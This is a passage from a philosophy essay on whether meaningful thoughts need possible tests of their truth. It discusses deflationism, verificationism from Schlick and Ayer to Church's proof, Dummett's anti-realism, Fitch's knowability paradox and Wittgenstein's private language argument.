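Some philosophers deny that deflationism conflicts with truth-conditional accounts of meaning. Claire Horisk argues that the circle is harmless as long as we use truth and meaning to illuminate each other and don't try to reduce one to the other. Mark Lance thinks that deflationism of the kind Robert Brandom defends is compatible with any account of meaning, including a truth-conditional one. Critics of deflationism agree with Dummett that the two are incompatible, and take this as a reason to reject deflationism. 3:16 AM's *Truth*, for instance, treats truth as a primitive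 concept that we can't define but that helps to explain both meaning and assertion. Michael Devitt thinks that truth-conditional semantics is the only approach to meaning with any prospect of working.

Deflationists who accept Dummett's point have to explain meaning without using truth. In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) says his view began as a reaction to the writings of Dummett and Hilary Putnam, and he has developed a use theory of meaning to go with it. In this theory, a word has its meaning because of a basic pattern in people's acceptance of sentences containing it. Someone means *and* by "and" because she accepts "p and q" when she accepts both p and q. Someone means *red* by "red" partly because she is disposed to accept "That's red" when looking at something red.

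Field combines a sentence's computational role with what he calls indication. The computational role is how the sentence interacts with a person's other sentences when she reasons and decides. As for indication, if I tend to accept "It's raining" when it's raining nearby and not otherwise, my accepting it indicates rain, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates temperature.

Brandom explains content in terms of inference. To make a claim is to take on a commitment that others can ask you to justify. The claim's content depends on what it commits you to, what would entitle you to it, and what it is incompatible with. If you say that a figure is a triangle, you are committed to its having three sides, and you can't also be entitled to say that it is a circle. Brandom therefore accepts a version of Aristotle's point that a speaker says something only by excluding something.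 But he explains exclusion as a relation between commitments, without appealing to truth.

It remains an open question whether any of these theories is adequate. In *Meaning's Role in Truth*, Travis raises a different problem for deflationists by arguing that what words mean doesn't by itself determine when they would be true. Suppose someone says "The kettle is empty" when there is a spoonful of water at the bottom. This is true if said to someone who wants tea, but arguably false if said to someone about to pack the kettle in a suitcase with her passport, even though the words mean the same both times. Travis thinks that truth requires words to have the uses they should have in the circumstances in which someone speaks them, and that the deflationist's list of platitudes omits this requirement. A deflationist could reply by applying the schema to what the speaker said on each occasion,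 but she would then need an account of how the occasion contributes to what the speaker said, which the schema doesn't provide.

### Whether a demand for tests comes back

If deflationists are right, the argument from meaning has a short answer. The thought that the melted coin landed heads is true if and only if the coin landed heads. Anyone who grants that this thought has content must also grant that it has this truth-condition, even though the coin has been melted. The argument's first premise is then true but trivial. The thought has a truth-condition because it has content, not the other way round, so nobody can show that it lacks content by showing first that it lacks a truth-condition.

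The schema also makes it hard to equate a claim's being true with our having good reason to assert it. Crispin Wright pointed out that "not" affects the two differently. If it isn't true that the coin landed heads, then by the schema the coin didn't land heads, and so it is true that it didn't. But if nobody has good reason to say that the coin landed heads, it doesn't follow that anybody has good reason to say that it didn't, and with the melted coin nobody has good reason to say either. If "true" just meant "what someone has good reason to assert", it would follow that the coin didn't land heads and also that it didn't fail to land heads, which is a contradiction. Ian Rumfitt replied that "not true" might instead be a way of rejecting a claim, which we may use only when we have positive grounds against the claim. This blocks the contradiction, because we have no grounds against either claim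 about the coin.

But the deflationist's short answer applies only to thoughts that have content, and the schema doesn't show which ones do. In an example from *The Useful Idea of Truth*, a literature professor teaches that a novelist, Elaine, is a "post-utopian", and that one can tell from the "colonial alienation" in her books. The students get marks for repeating this in the exam. We can put "Elaine is a post-utopian" in place of "p" in the schema, and the result sounds as good as any other instance. Yet *The Useful Idea of Truth* points out that the students may have learned only which phrase goes with which. If this sentence differs from the one about the coin, a deflationist has to find the difference in how people use them.

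Explaining meaning by use may bring tests back. A. J. Ayer was both a deflationist and the best-known defender in English of the verification principle, so the two views can be held together. If the rule for using a sentence is to accept it on certain evidence, then anyone who knows what the sentence means already knows a test for it. Dummett hoped to settle disputes in metaphysics through the philosophy of language, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains, and he came to think that understanding a sentence is, roughly, being able to recognize what would count for or against it. Someone who replaces truth-conditions with use therefore has not escaped the second premise, and still has to look at what her theory of use requires.

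The three theories don't seem to require a test for every sentence. In Horwich's theory, the rules attach to words. People learn to accept "That landed heads" when they see a coin lying head side up, and they learn "melted", "before" and "coin" in other ways. They can then combine these words into a sentence that nobody can check. In Brandom's theory, the sentence about the coin has a use even without a test, because whoever accepts it must deny that the coin landed tails and agree that a bet on heads would have won.

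A standard for meaning based on inference alone may admit too much, however. The students can infer "colonial alienation" from "post-utopian" and vice versa, but neither phrase seems to be connected to anything outside the classroom. Brandom's account includes such connections, since he counts the moves from perception to claims and from claims to action as part of how claims are used, and Field's includes them through indication. On both accounts, then, meaningful language as a whole probably needs some sentences that people accept more or less reliably in response to their surroundings. This amounts to requiring a test, but only for some sentences, and the test can be far from infallible.

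A theory of use may not establish even this much, because a rule for accepting a sentence need not be a test of its truth. Someone who sees a distant tower that looks round, and has no reason for suspicion, follows the rules of English when she says it is round, even if the tower is square. Sextus Empiricus went along with appearances in this way without committing himself to a criterion of truth. Field's notion of indication is stronger than a rule for acceptance, because a sentence indicates rain only if it is raining when people accept it. But a skeptic will ask why meaning has to involve indication as well as rules for acceptance.

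### Speakers without a norm of truth

Huw Price agrees with deflationists that truth has no hidden nature, but thinks they have overlooked what truth does in conversation. He argues this in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), and Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version in 1999 at a workshop with the philosopher Richard Rorty at the Australian National University.

Price imagines a community, the Mo'ans, whose assertions are merely opinionated. They have a norm of sincerity, which forbids saying what you don't believe, and a norm of justification, which forbids believing things without adequate grounds of your own, but they have no norm of truth. Suppose two Mo'ans look at a tower from different places, and one says it's round while the other says it's square. If both are sincere and justified by what they have seen, the Mo'ans would find nothing to criticize. They would treat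 the difference in opinion as we treat two people ordering different dishes in a restaurant.

Unlike the Mo'ans, when we notice that two people disagree about the shape of a tower, we assume that at least one of them is wrong, even before we know which. This assumption gives both of them a reason to keep talking, and it is the friction in Price's title. He doubts that the Mo'ans disagree with each other in any sense that matters.

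The deflationist's schema would not be enough to put this right. Kolbel's *Faultless disagreement* sets out an argument from disagreement to mistake. Suppose that A believes that p and B believes that not-p. If p, then B believes something that isn't true. If not-p, then A does. Either way, one of them believes something that isn't true, and has therefore made a mistake. The Mo'ans could adopt a word "true" that obeys the schema and follow all but the last step of this argument. They would have no reason to move from "not true" to "mistake", because nothing in their practice makes it a fault to believe something that isn't true.

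Deflationists reply that we criticize people for saying that snow is green when it isn't, or that the tower is round when it isn't, and that none of these criticisms mentions truth. We need the word "true" only to sum them up, as we needed it for everything Smith says. Field and Horwich conclude that truth can be a norm of assertion without being more than the schema allows. That seems right about the *word*, but Price can still say that the Mo'ans make none of these criticisms, and that a complete account of "true" ought to mention a practice that gives the word so much of its point. Price calls the role of this norm coordinative, and remains an expressivist about truth. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) offers a different account, based on Brandom's analysis of assertion, in which speakers use "true" to acknowledge or refuse to acknowledge one another's authority. On this account, Price's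 argument against deflationism fails.

For the argument from meaning, it matters more whether the Mo'ans have thoughts with content. I see no obvious reason why they couldn't. A Mo'an who walks up to the tower and sees its corners will stop saying it's round, because she won't hold both opinions at once. Her opinions exclude one another even if they don't exclude anybody else's. If that is enough for content, then content requires less than a norm of truth, and certainly less than a method for finding out who is right. Davidson would have disagreed, since he held that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken.

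As Knowles (2026) describes the dispute, Rorty objected to Price that truth is not a norm or a goal of inquiry, though he accepted that we can't reduce it to justification or usefulness. He thought that we can't aim at something we wouldn't recognize if we reached it, and that we only ever recognize that a belief is well justified. This argument again requires a test, now for what we can aim at instead of what we can mean. The requirement seems too strict, because people often aim at things they will never be able to check. A woman who writes a will wants her money to go to her grandchildren, though she won't be there to see whether it does.

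## Whether a truth-condition needs a possible test

The argument from meaning also needs its second premise, that there is a difference between a thought's being true and its being false only if there could be some way to find out which it is. Philosophers defended this premise in two main ways in the twentieth century. Members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that we give a sentence its meaning by saying how to verify it. Michael Dummett later argued that nobody could learn, or show that they had learned, what it is for a sentence to be true when nobody can tell that it is true.

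### Why the Vienna Circle tied meaning to verification

In *Meaning and verification* (1936), Schlick wrote that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He thought that when we ask what a sentence means, we want to know when to use it, and so which conditions would make it true and which would make it false. Someone can explain these conditions in other words, but if we don't know those words, she has to explain them too. At some point she has to show us something, as a parent does by pointing at a blue object and saying "blue". Words like "because" and "again" need more complicated demonstrations. Schlick concluded that every meaning ultimately depends on experience, and he took this to be the same as depending on the possibility of verification.

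Schlick draws a conclusion about sentences from his argument about pointing, which is about words. He defended this step by saying that a person can know every word in a sentence without understanding the sentence. If a friend asked him to take her to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England, he wouldn't know what to do, because English has no rule for multiplying a color. He was right about that sentence, but English does have rules for saying that a coin landed heads before somebody melted it. His example therefore doesn't show that the sentence about the coin needs a test of its own.

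Schlick also appealed to Einstein, who explained what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous by describing an experiment to test whether they are. Some philosophers objected that they already knew what it meant, but they had assumed that simultaneity is the same for all observers, which is false. The example helps Schlick by showing that asking for a test can expose a hidden assumption, but it doesn't show that a sentence without a test has no meaning.

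As Uebel explains in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (2019), members of the Circle held at least two views. One was a theory of what a sentence's meaning consists in, which Ludwig Wittgenstein put to Schlick and Friedrich Waismann in conversation in December 1929. The other was a criterion for whether a sentence has a meaning at all, which Rudolf Carnap had proposed in 1928. The criterion is easier to meet, because stating what a sentence means takes conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for its truth, while either kind is enough to show that it means something. The second premise of the argument from meaning requires only a criterion, so someone who accepts the premise can still say that a sentence about the moon is about the moon, and not about how astronomers would check it.

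### From conclusive verification to possible evidence

Wittgenstein told Schlick and Waismann that if we can never completely verify a proposition, we can't have meant anything by it. This rules out scientific laws as meaningful propositions. "Arsenic is poisonous" covers all the arsenic there will ever be, and no finite number of observations could establish it. Schlick and Wittgenstein accepted this consequence and said that laws are really instructions for forming statements. Carnap and Hans Hahn disagreed, and by 1932 they were counting laws as meaningful as long as observable predictions followed from them.

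*Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, explains that requiring conclusive refutation instead fails too, because no finite number of observations could refute "There is at least one red swan." Requiring that either proof or refutation be possible doesn't work either, because some ordinary sentences allow neither. To prove that every lock has a key, you would have to know that you had examined every lock, and to refute it, you would have to know that you had tried every key in the world in some lock. "Most ravens are black" raises similar problems, and so do statements about electrons, which explain what we observe but don't follow from it.

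In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer asked only whether any observation would be relevant to a statement's truth or falsehood, and the observation needed only to be possible in principle. Although no rocket could then take anyone to the far side of the moon, Ayer knew what he would look for there to find out whether it had mountains. But he couldn't conceive of any observation that would show whether the Absolute, some idealist philosophers' name for reality as a whole, takes part in evolution and progress.

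What counts as testable "in principle" depends on the kind of possibility meant. Schlick noticed that we learn what the laws of nature permit by experience, and only roughly. He could certainly lift a book and probably a table, doubted that he could lift a billiard table, and knew he couldn't lift a car. If meaning depended on this kind of possibility, sentences would be meaningful to different degrees, and we might need years of trying to find out whether a sentence meant anything. But we have to understand a sentence before we can test it. Schlick concluded that a test needs only to be *logically* possible. Carnap, according to Uebel, required a test that the laws of nature permit.

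The difference matters for the photon that has crossed the cosmic horizon. Detecting it again is physically impossible but logically possible, so the claim that it still exists meets Schlick's criterion and may fail Carnap's. Schlick's version is easier to believe but less useful against a skeptic, who can agree that a test of his beliefs is logically possible and still deny that any of us has one.

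### Church's proof

In 1936 Ayer tried to define when an observation is relevant to a statement. He proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises don't entail alone. Isaiah Berlin noticed that this put no limit on the other premises. Take "The Absolute is lazy" and add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is red." Together they entail "This is red," which the added premise doesn't entail alone. The same method works for any sentence, so Ayer's proposal would count every sentence as meaningful.

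For the second edition, in 1946, Ayer limited the premises by defining two kinds of verifiability:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with some observation statements it entails another that they don't entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with some other premises it entails an observation statement that they don't entail alone, and each of those premises is analytic (true because of what its words mean), directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

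The logician Alonzo Church showed in a review that this definition excludes almost nothing. Take three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. For example, let O1 be "It's raining," O2 "The kettle is hot" and O3 "The cat is asleep." Let S be any statement at all, and let C be this one:

(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

If S is "The Absolute is lazy," then C is the claim that either it isn't raining and the kettle is hot, or the cat is asleep and the Absolute isn't lazy. The proof has four steps:

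1. Add O1 to C. If it's raining, the first half of C is false, so the second half is true and the cat is asleep. C and O1 together entail O3, and O1 alone doesn't, so C is directly verifiable.
2. Now add S to C. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half of C is false, so the first half is true and the kettle is hot. C and S together entail O2.
3. Suppose that C alone doesn't entail O2. Then S is indirectly verifiable, because C is a premise that Ayer's definition permits.
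4. Suppose instead that C alone does entail O2. Then each half of C must entail it, so O3 and not-S together entail O2. O3 alone doesn't, so not-S is directly verifiable.

So either S or its negation passes, and it would be odd to call a statement nonsense while granting that its denial makes sense. "The Absolute is lazy" passes at step 3, because the cat could be asleep and the Absolute not lazy without the kettle being hot.

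Carl Hempel raised a simpler difficulty. Under Ayer's definition, "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" is meaningful because it entails "This is red." Suppose that every meaningful statement is true or false, and that the thing is red. Then "The Absolute is lazy" must be true if the whole statement is true and false if it is false, so the supposed nonsense has a truth-value. The problem arises because Ayer's definition depends on which observations follow from a whole sentence, so a sentence can count as meaningful even if part of it contributes nothing to those observations.

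These proofs refute definitions, but someone might still have a good idea of what testing is without being able to define it. *Verificationism Revisited*, a later defense of the principle, makes this reply and points out that we couldn't recognize counterexamples to Ayer's definition unless we already had such an idea.

### Whether the principle passes its own test

The verification principle requires every meaningful statement to be either analytic or testable by experience. In 1937, A. C. Ewing objected that the principle itself is neither. It's hard to think of a sensory experience that would count against it, and it doesn't seem to be true by the definition of "meaningful". If so, the principle is meaningless by its own standard.

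Carnap replied that the principle is a convention, a proposal about how to use language. Proposals aren't true or false, so they don't have to meet a standard for statements. But nobody has to accept this proposal, and *Verificationism Revisited* objects that a convention gives us no reason to call anything meaningless. The reply also doesn't help the argument from meaning, which depends on its second premise being true, because a decision about how to use the word "meaningful" can't deprive anyone's thoughts of content.

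Wittgenstein had called his own propositions nonsensical and compared them to a ladder that the reader throws away after climbing it. Sextus Empiricus had used the same image for skeptical arguments. It suits the skeptic better, because he can show his opponents where their premises lead without believing them, whereas a verificationist whose principle turns out to be nonsense has told the reader nothing.

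Schlick would have rejected both replies. He thought he was only describing how people already give sentences their meaning, in science and in everyday life. Experience can test such a description, so the charge of self-defeat fails. But then the principle has to fit what people do, and they seem to understand many sentences before thinking about how someone might verify them.

### A version that allows more kinds of evidence

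According to *Verificationism Revisited*, a statement is meaningful if and only if it is logically possible to have evidence for or against it, where evidence includes simplicity, explanatory power and thought experiments as well as what we learn from the senses. Suppose everything in the universe, including our rulers, contracted overnight. No measurement would reveal the change, but the hypothesis that nothing contracted is simpler, which is evidence of a kind against the contraction. With evidence understood this broadly, the principle easily passes its own test, because people can argue for and against it as they do with any other philosophical doctrine.

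Even this relaxed version conflicts with skepticism. Sextus argued that every chain of justification goes in a circle, goes on forever or stops at something unjustified, and that none of these will do. If he was right that nothing could ever justify a statement, the principle implies that no statement has a meaning. This is nearly the argument from meaning itself. Yet *Verificationism Revisited* denies that we can use the principle in this way. We would first need a reason to believe it, and the natural way to get one is to check it against sentences that are plainly meaningful, such as "There is a tree in front of me." The skeptic thinks that nobody could have evidence for that sentence, so we would have to refute him before we could count it in the principle's favor. (Barry Stroud had made much the same point.)

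The essay also argues that we can't use the principle to expose nonsense. We know that no measurement would reveal an overnight contraction because the rulers would have contracted too, and we couldn't reason like this unless we understood the hypothesis. This is a serious objection to stricter versions of the principle, because if we find out that a claim is untestable by working out what would follow if it were true, we already know what its truth would involve.

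### Beliefs that make no difference to experience

Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, defend a stricter view. *This Territory Does Not Exist* argues that a belief is meaningless unless it constrains what we expect to experience, with an exception for mathematics. A theory that mentions photons predicts what our instruments will show. Adding that photons "really exist" doesn't change those predictions, so on this view the addition means nothing. Likewise, once Yudkowsky's photon passes the horizon, "it still exists" and "it no longer exists" are equally meaningless, and the same goes for trees in a forest that nobody visits.

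Several commenters objected that the principle makes no difference to our expectations either. The author replied that the principle applies only to claims about what exists, and isn't such a claim itself. But the reason for calling such claims meaningless was that they don't affect what we expect, and that reason applies to the principle too.

Another commenter imagined rolling a die, seeing a six, and then erasing the memory, and asked whether the statement that it was a six becomes meaningless. The author said yes, because it no longer matters to any prediction. That is consistent, but it implies that a sentence can lose its meaning even though every word in it means what it did before. A third commenter pointed out that physicists have to discuss how to detect a hypothetical particle before anyone builds the detector. On the author's view, if the particle turned out to be undetectable,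 their discussion would have been meaningless all along, even though they understood each other well enough to plan experiments. The author answered that they were really discussing whether two theories make different predictions. But they would have to understand the new theory to work out what it predicts.

*The Short Case for Verificationism*, from September 2020, argues from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a "level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists:

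1. It is possible that there is such a multiverse, and if so, we can't know that we aren't in it.
2. If we are in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we are in some worlds where they are true and in others where they aren't.
3. So we can't know that claims about what exists in our world are meaningful.

One commenter observed that this would show only that we can't know verificationism to be false, not that it's true. They also doubted the second step, because it assumes that I am all of my copies at once. I might instead be one of them and not know which, and then there would be a fact about what exists in my world. Another commenter objected that a question can be meaningful even if nobody can answer it. The second step also seems to undermine itself, because a claim that is true in some worlds and false in others must already have a content for those worlds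 to match or fail to match. For example, "It's raining" is meaningful even though it's true in some cities and false in others.

### Dummett on learning and showing what we understand

Dummett based his case on communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) sets out two of his arguments. It illustrates them with the question of whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock, which we will almost certainly never be able to answer.

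According to the *acquisition argument*, a child could not learn what such a sentence means if its meaning were a truth-condition that could hold without anyone being able to tell. Children learn meanings from how people use sentences. Adults say "It's raining" when it rains, and the child can notice both the rain and the words. But nobody can now detect Socrates' sneeze, so nobody says "Socrates sneezed that night" in response to it, and the child would have nothing to learn that truth-condition from.

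The *manifestation argument* concerns how anyone could show that she understands the sentence. Suppose you claim to know what it is for the sentence to be true, whether or not anybody could find out. You can show that you know what would be evidence of a sneeze, for example by looking for a witness, but whatever you do will be a response to evidence, not to the undetectable fact. Dummett held that a statement's meaning consists entirely in its role in communication, as a chess piece's powers consist in its role in the game. People who agree completely about how to use a statement therefore agree about its meaning, and knowledge that could make no difference to anyone's use of it isn't knowledge of its meaning.

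Dummett didn't need to call the sentence about Socrates nonsense, as Ayer had called the sentence about the Absolute, because we know what would count in its favor. He gave up the assumption that it must be true or false whatever the evidence. Philosophers call people who follow him in this anti-realists. They have no grounds for saying that Socrates sneezed or for saying that he didn't, so they won't assert that he either did or didn't, though they don't deny it. They usually adopt intuitionistic logic, which mathematicians developed on the view that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it.

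### What the use of a sentence can show

The most common reply to both arguments is that we understand the sentence about Socrates by understanding its parts. A child learns "sneeze" from sneezes she hears, "asleep" from people she sees sleeping, and "the night before" from nights she remembers. Once she also learns how to put words together, she can understand the whole sentence without having any special relation to a sneeze in ancient Athens. She shows that she understands it by using the same words correctly elsewhere.

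Anti-realists answer that this explains how she puts the sentence together, but not why its truth should be independent of evidence. In their view, we learn to use "true" where we can check, and then carry it over to cases where it doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way someone could learn to extend it correctly. We say that a coin will land heads or tails without knowing which, so we can be justified in asserting "A or B" when we aren't justified in asserting either part. Similarly, there is a definite number of dinosaurs that ever lived, and every whole number is odd or even, so that number is odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which. Someone who follows this reasoning understands how "The number of dinosaurs was odd" could be true even if nobody can verify it.

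Requiring a possible test excludes little if the test can be one that a past observer could have carried out. An anti-realist could accept the conclusion about the dinosaurs because somebody could in principle have counted them, but somebody could in principle also have sat up with Socrates.

John McDowell argued that a speaker's use of words can show more of what she understands than Dummett allowed. Sometimes we can simply see that another person is in pain, and sometimes he hides it. Someone who recognizes visible pain shows that she knows what kind of thing pain is, and hidden pain is the same kind of thing, so she doesn't need a separate ability for hidden cases. This seems right for pain and sneezes, but it helps less with a kind of thing nobody could ever detect, because there would be no visible cases to learn from.

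Edward Craig questioned why behavior has to settle what people understand. To communicate, we need reasonable grounds for supposing that others mean what we mean, and their resemblance to us in other ways can provide these, even if nothing they do proves it. Michael Devitt held that understanding a sentence is a skill rather than knowledge of its truth-condition. In his view, the sentence can get its truth-condition from the way its words are connected to things in the world, whether or not the speaker knows anything about this connection. Both replies are plausible to people who already think of understanding as a state of mind with many effects, but Dummett didn't think of it that way.

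Some experiments also suggest that people grasp more than their answers reveal. Psychologists gave university students arguments such as "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels." Most students wrongly judged that the conclusion doesn't follow. But Wim De Neys found that they answered more slowly and less confidently than with arguments whose conclusions were true, and that their skin conductance showed more arousal. He concluded that they had recognized the logical rule without acting on it. Dummett could reply that these are still public signs of understanding, though not signs that speakers use to communicate.

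One can also agree with Dummett that meaning is use but disagree about what use is. Dummett said his argument drew heavily on Wittgenstein. de Queiroz (2025), in *From the Notebooks to the Investigations and Beyond*, argues from Wittgenstein's manuscripts that what we do with a statement and what follows from it are a more important part of its use than the conditions for asserting it. On this account, someone can show that she understands the sentence about Socrates by concluding from it that he was still breathing that night, even if she has no way to test whether the sentence is true.

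### If every truth is knowable, somebody knows every truth

If no statement can be true unless somebody could know it, as Dummett held, then a short proof shows that every truth is in fact known by somebody at some time. An anonymous referee sent the proof to the logician Frederic Fitch in 1945, and Fitch published a version in 1963. In 2005, scholars discovered that the referee was Alonzo Church, who also refuted Ayer's definition.

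The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the proof in full. Let "Kp" mean that somebody at some time knows that p. The proof assumes that for any p, if p, then possibly Kp. Now suppose there is a truth nobody ever knows, such as the number of hairs on Socrates's head on a particular night.

1. p and not-Kp. (This is the supposition that p is true and nobody ever knows it.)
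2. If p and not-Kp, then possibly K(p and not-Kp). (The assumption applies to every truth, so it applies to line 1.)
3. Possibly K(p and not-Kp). (This follows from lines 1 and 2.)
4. K(p and not-Kp). (Suppose, to see what happens, that somebody did know it.)
5. Kp and K(not-Kp). (Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them.)
6. Kp and not-Kp. (Nobody can know something false, so the second half of line 5 gives us not-Kp. This is a contradiction.)
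7. Not-K(p and not-Kp). (The supposition in line 4 must therefore be false.)
8. Necessarily, not-K(p and not-Kp). (Lines 4 to 7 used only logic and the meaning of "know," so they hold in any possible situation.)
9. It is not possible that K(p and not-Kp). (This contradicts line 3.)
10. There is no p such that p and not-Kp. (The supposition in line 1 led to the contradiction, so we reject it.)
11. For every p, if p, then Kp.

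Hardly anyone can believe line 11 of the proof. The proof relies on the fact that if you found out how many hairs Socrates had, it would no longer be true that nobody ever knows the number. Replacing knowledge with rational belief doesn't avoid the problem, because there are similar proofs for rational belief.

Timothy Williamson suggested that anti-realists could stop at line 10, because the step to line 11 infers that a claim is true from a proof that it can't be false, and intuitionistic logic doesn't allow that inference. But even in intuitionistic logic, line 10 implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then not-p. Nobody will ever know either way about the melted coin, so we again get the contradiction that it didn't land heads and didn't fail to. To avoid this, intuitionists say only that not every statement gets decided, and refuse to name a statement that never will be. But it's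 hard to see what could still decide how the coin landed.

Other philosophers have restricted what has to be knowable:

- Dorothy Edgington required only that if p is *actually* true, somebody in some possible situation could know that it is actually true. A person who did count Socrates's hairs in another possible situation might know that in ours nobody ever does. Williamson objected that she would have no way to single out our situation from all the others, since by "actual" she would mean her own.
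- Jonathan Kvanvig held that "nobody ever knows" is about different people in different possible situations, so that we can't substitute line 1 into the assumption without changing what it's about. Williamson replied that a sentence's meaning something different in another speaker's mouth doesn't make it shift like this when we use it.
- Neil Tennant limited the assumption to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes line 1.
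- Dummett himself limited it to "basic" statements, and explained the truth of compound ones through their parts. This excludes line 1 too, along with many compound statements that people obviously can know.

Critics complained that Tennant and Dummett had no reason for their restrictions except to avoid the proof. Williamson also tried to rebuild the paradox within Tennant's limits. Let p be "There is a piece of Roman pottery at that spot," and let n be the number of books now on his desk. He considered the statement "p, and if anyone ever knows that p, then n is even." If p is true and nobody ever knows it, the whole statement is true, because the "if" part of its conditional is false. If somebody could know the statement, then in that situation she would know that p, and n would be even. A number that is even in one possible situation is even in all of them, so n is even. The same reasoning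 with "odd" shows that n is odd. Tennant answered that one of the two statements must involve an impossibility, such as 13 being even. Nobody could know that statement without contradiction, so his restriction excludes it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof goes wrong and, if so, where.

*Verificationism Revisited* accepts the proof but denies that it affects verificationism. A thermometer may change the temperature of the liquid you put it in, but you can work out what the temperature would have been without it. Similarly, if I discover that p, I make it false that nobody ever knows that p, but I also learn that the statement would have been true if I hadn't looked. There can therefore be evidence about the statement even though nobody could know it while it's true. This rescues the relaxed principle, but with a method of this kind we learn what would have been the case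 if nobody had used it, and the second premise seemed to mean a method for telling what is the case.

### A test for each statement and tests for some

Schlick's argument about pointing and Dummett's argument about children both support the requirement that, for every basic concept, some statements containing it have a possible test. If nobody could ever tell that anything was blue, or that anybody had sneezed, it would be hard to explain how we came to talk about blue things and sneezes. To support the requirement that every statement have a possible test, both arguments would need the further assumption that people can't understand a new sentence from its parts, but people understand new sentences that way all the time.

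Yudkowsky, whom *This Territory Does Not Exist* quotes, gives the example of a chocolate cake that forms in the center of the Sun and then dissolves. No experience would show us whether this happened. But we have seen cakes and the Sun, and we know what it is for one thing to be inside another. Yudkowsky concludes that the claim is meaningful and almost certainly false. By contrast, the students who learned to call a novelist "post-utopian" could not check any statement containing that word against a novel. We can explain what was wrong with their sentence by requiring only that each concept appear in some statement we can check.

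A sentence can meet this requirement and still not make sense, as "three times as blue" shows. A sentence that nobody could ever test can also meet it. To use the requirement against a skeptic, someone would have to show that the skeptic's position leaves no possible tests for *any* statement containing the concepts he uses.

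## Seeming right and being right: Wittgenstein and Kripke

The sentence about the melted coin makes sense even though nobody can test it, because people can check its words in other sentences. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considered a word that nobody else could check in any sentence, because it stood for a sensation that only the speaker could know about. He argued that such a word would mean nothing, even to the speaker. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* sets out the reasoning like this:

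1. In any possible language, there is a difference between being right and seeming right.
2. In a private language, there is no such difference.
3. So there can't be a private language.

The first line is plausible for ordinary words. "Table" is a word rather than a squiggle because some uses of it are correct and others aren't. If calling a thing a table always made it one, nobody would learn anything from hearing that it was a table. The second line is harder to defend. Philosophers disagree about whether it assumes that a meaningful statement needs a possible test. If it does, the argument can't support that premise.

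### Judgments that can't be mistaken

Nobody can be wrong in thinking "I exist," but it is still a meaningful thought, and it is only contingently true, since anyone who thinks it might never have been born. So the first line of argument is too strong as it stands when people summarize it, as they sometimes do, by saying that a judgment no one could be wrong about is not a judgment.

"I am in pain" is a harder case. Crispin Wright points out in *Self Knowledge the Wittgensteinian Legacy* (2000) that it makes no sense to ask someone who says this how she can tell. If she understands the words and is sincere, what she says is true. Wittgenstein thought that such sentences don't describe anything. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which replace the crying. But "I am in pain" contradicts a doctor who says "She isn't in pain," and the doctor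 can be wrong. Pain also doesn't depend on anyone judging that it is there, since babies feel pain before they can make judgments about it.

Castañeda (1967), in *Private Language Problem*, describes a rule that is a similar exception. A father tells his son, "If you think you need to delay your action, think that the numbers from 1 to 24 add up to 300." If the boy thinks he is obeying this rule, then he thinks that he needs to delay and that the numbers add up to 300, so he is obeying it. He can't wrongly believe that he is following the rule, but he can still break it by losing his temper and acting at once.

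These examples suggest a weaker principle, that a judgment can be immune to error as long as its being true is more than its seeming true to the person who makes it.

### The diary

Wittgenstein used "private language" to mean a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know. A diary in code doesn't qualify, because someone else could break the code. Nor does the language of people who speak only to themselves, since an explorer who watched them might learn to translate it. Hardly anyone has claimed to speak a private language, but some theories of meaning seem to imply that we all do. *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* gives the example of John Locke, who held that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind and that nobody else can observe these ideas.

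Our ordinary words for sensations aren't private in this sense, because other people notice when we wince and groan. Wittgenstein therefore imagined a sensation with no outward signs. A man wants to keep a record of it, so he writes "S" in a calendar every day he has it. Because he can't define "S" in other words, he concentrates on the sensation as he writes, as if pointing to it inwardly, and hopes this will help him remember the connection correctly. Some days later he has a sensation that seems the same, and he writes "S" again. Wittgenstein, speaking as the diarist, objects that he has no criterion of correctness: "whatever is going to seem right to me is right." If so, he says, we can't talk about "right" here.

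The diarist might try to check one memory against another. Someone who isn't sure when a train leaves can try to picture the timetable, but this helps only if the picture is accurate. She could check the picture against the printed timetable, whereas the diarist has only his memory to go on. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

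Now suppose the diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S," a manometer shows that his blood pressure has gone up. He can then use "S" to tell that his blood pressure is rising without the instrument. But Wittgenstein points out that it no longer matters whether he has recognized the sensation correctly, because he would predict the reading just as well even if he got it wrong every time. He has given "S" a standard, but one that anybody can understand, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, "S" could now simply mean "blood pressure rising."

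### Two readings of "no criterion of correctness"

For a long time, most readers thought the diarist's problem was his memory. If he wrote "S" for one sensation on Monday and a different one on Thursday, neither he nor anyone else could ever discover the mistake. People also misremember public things, but somebody can correct them. On this reading, it makes no sense to speak of being correct where no correction is possible.

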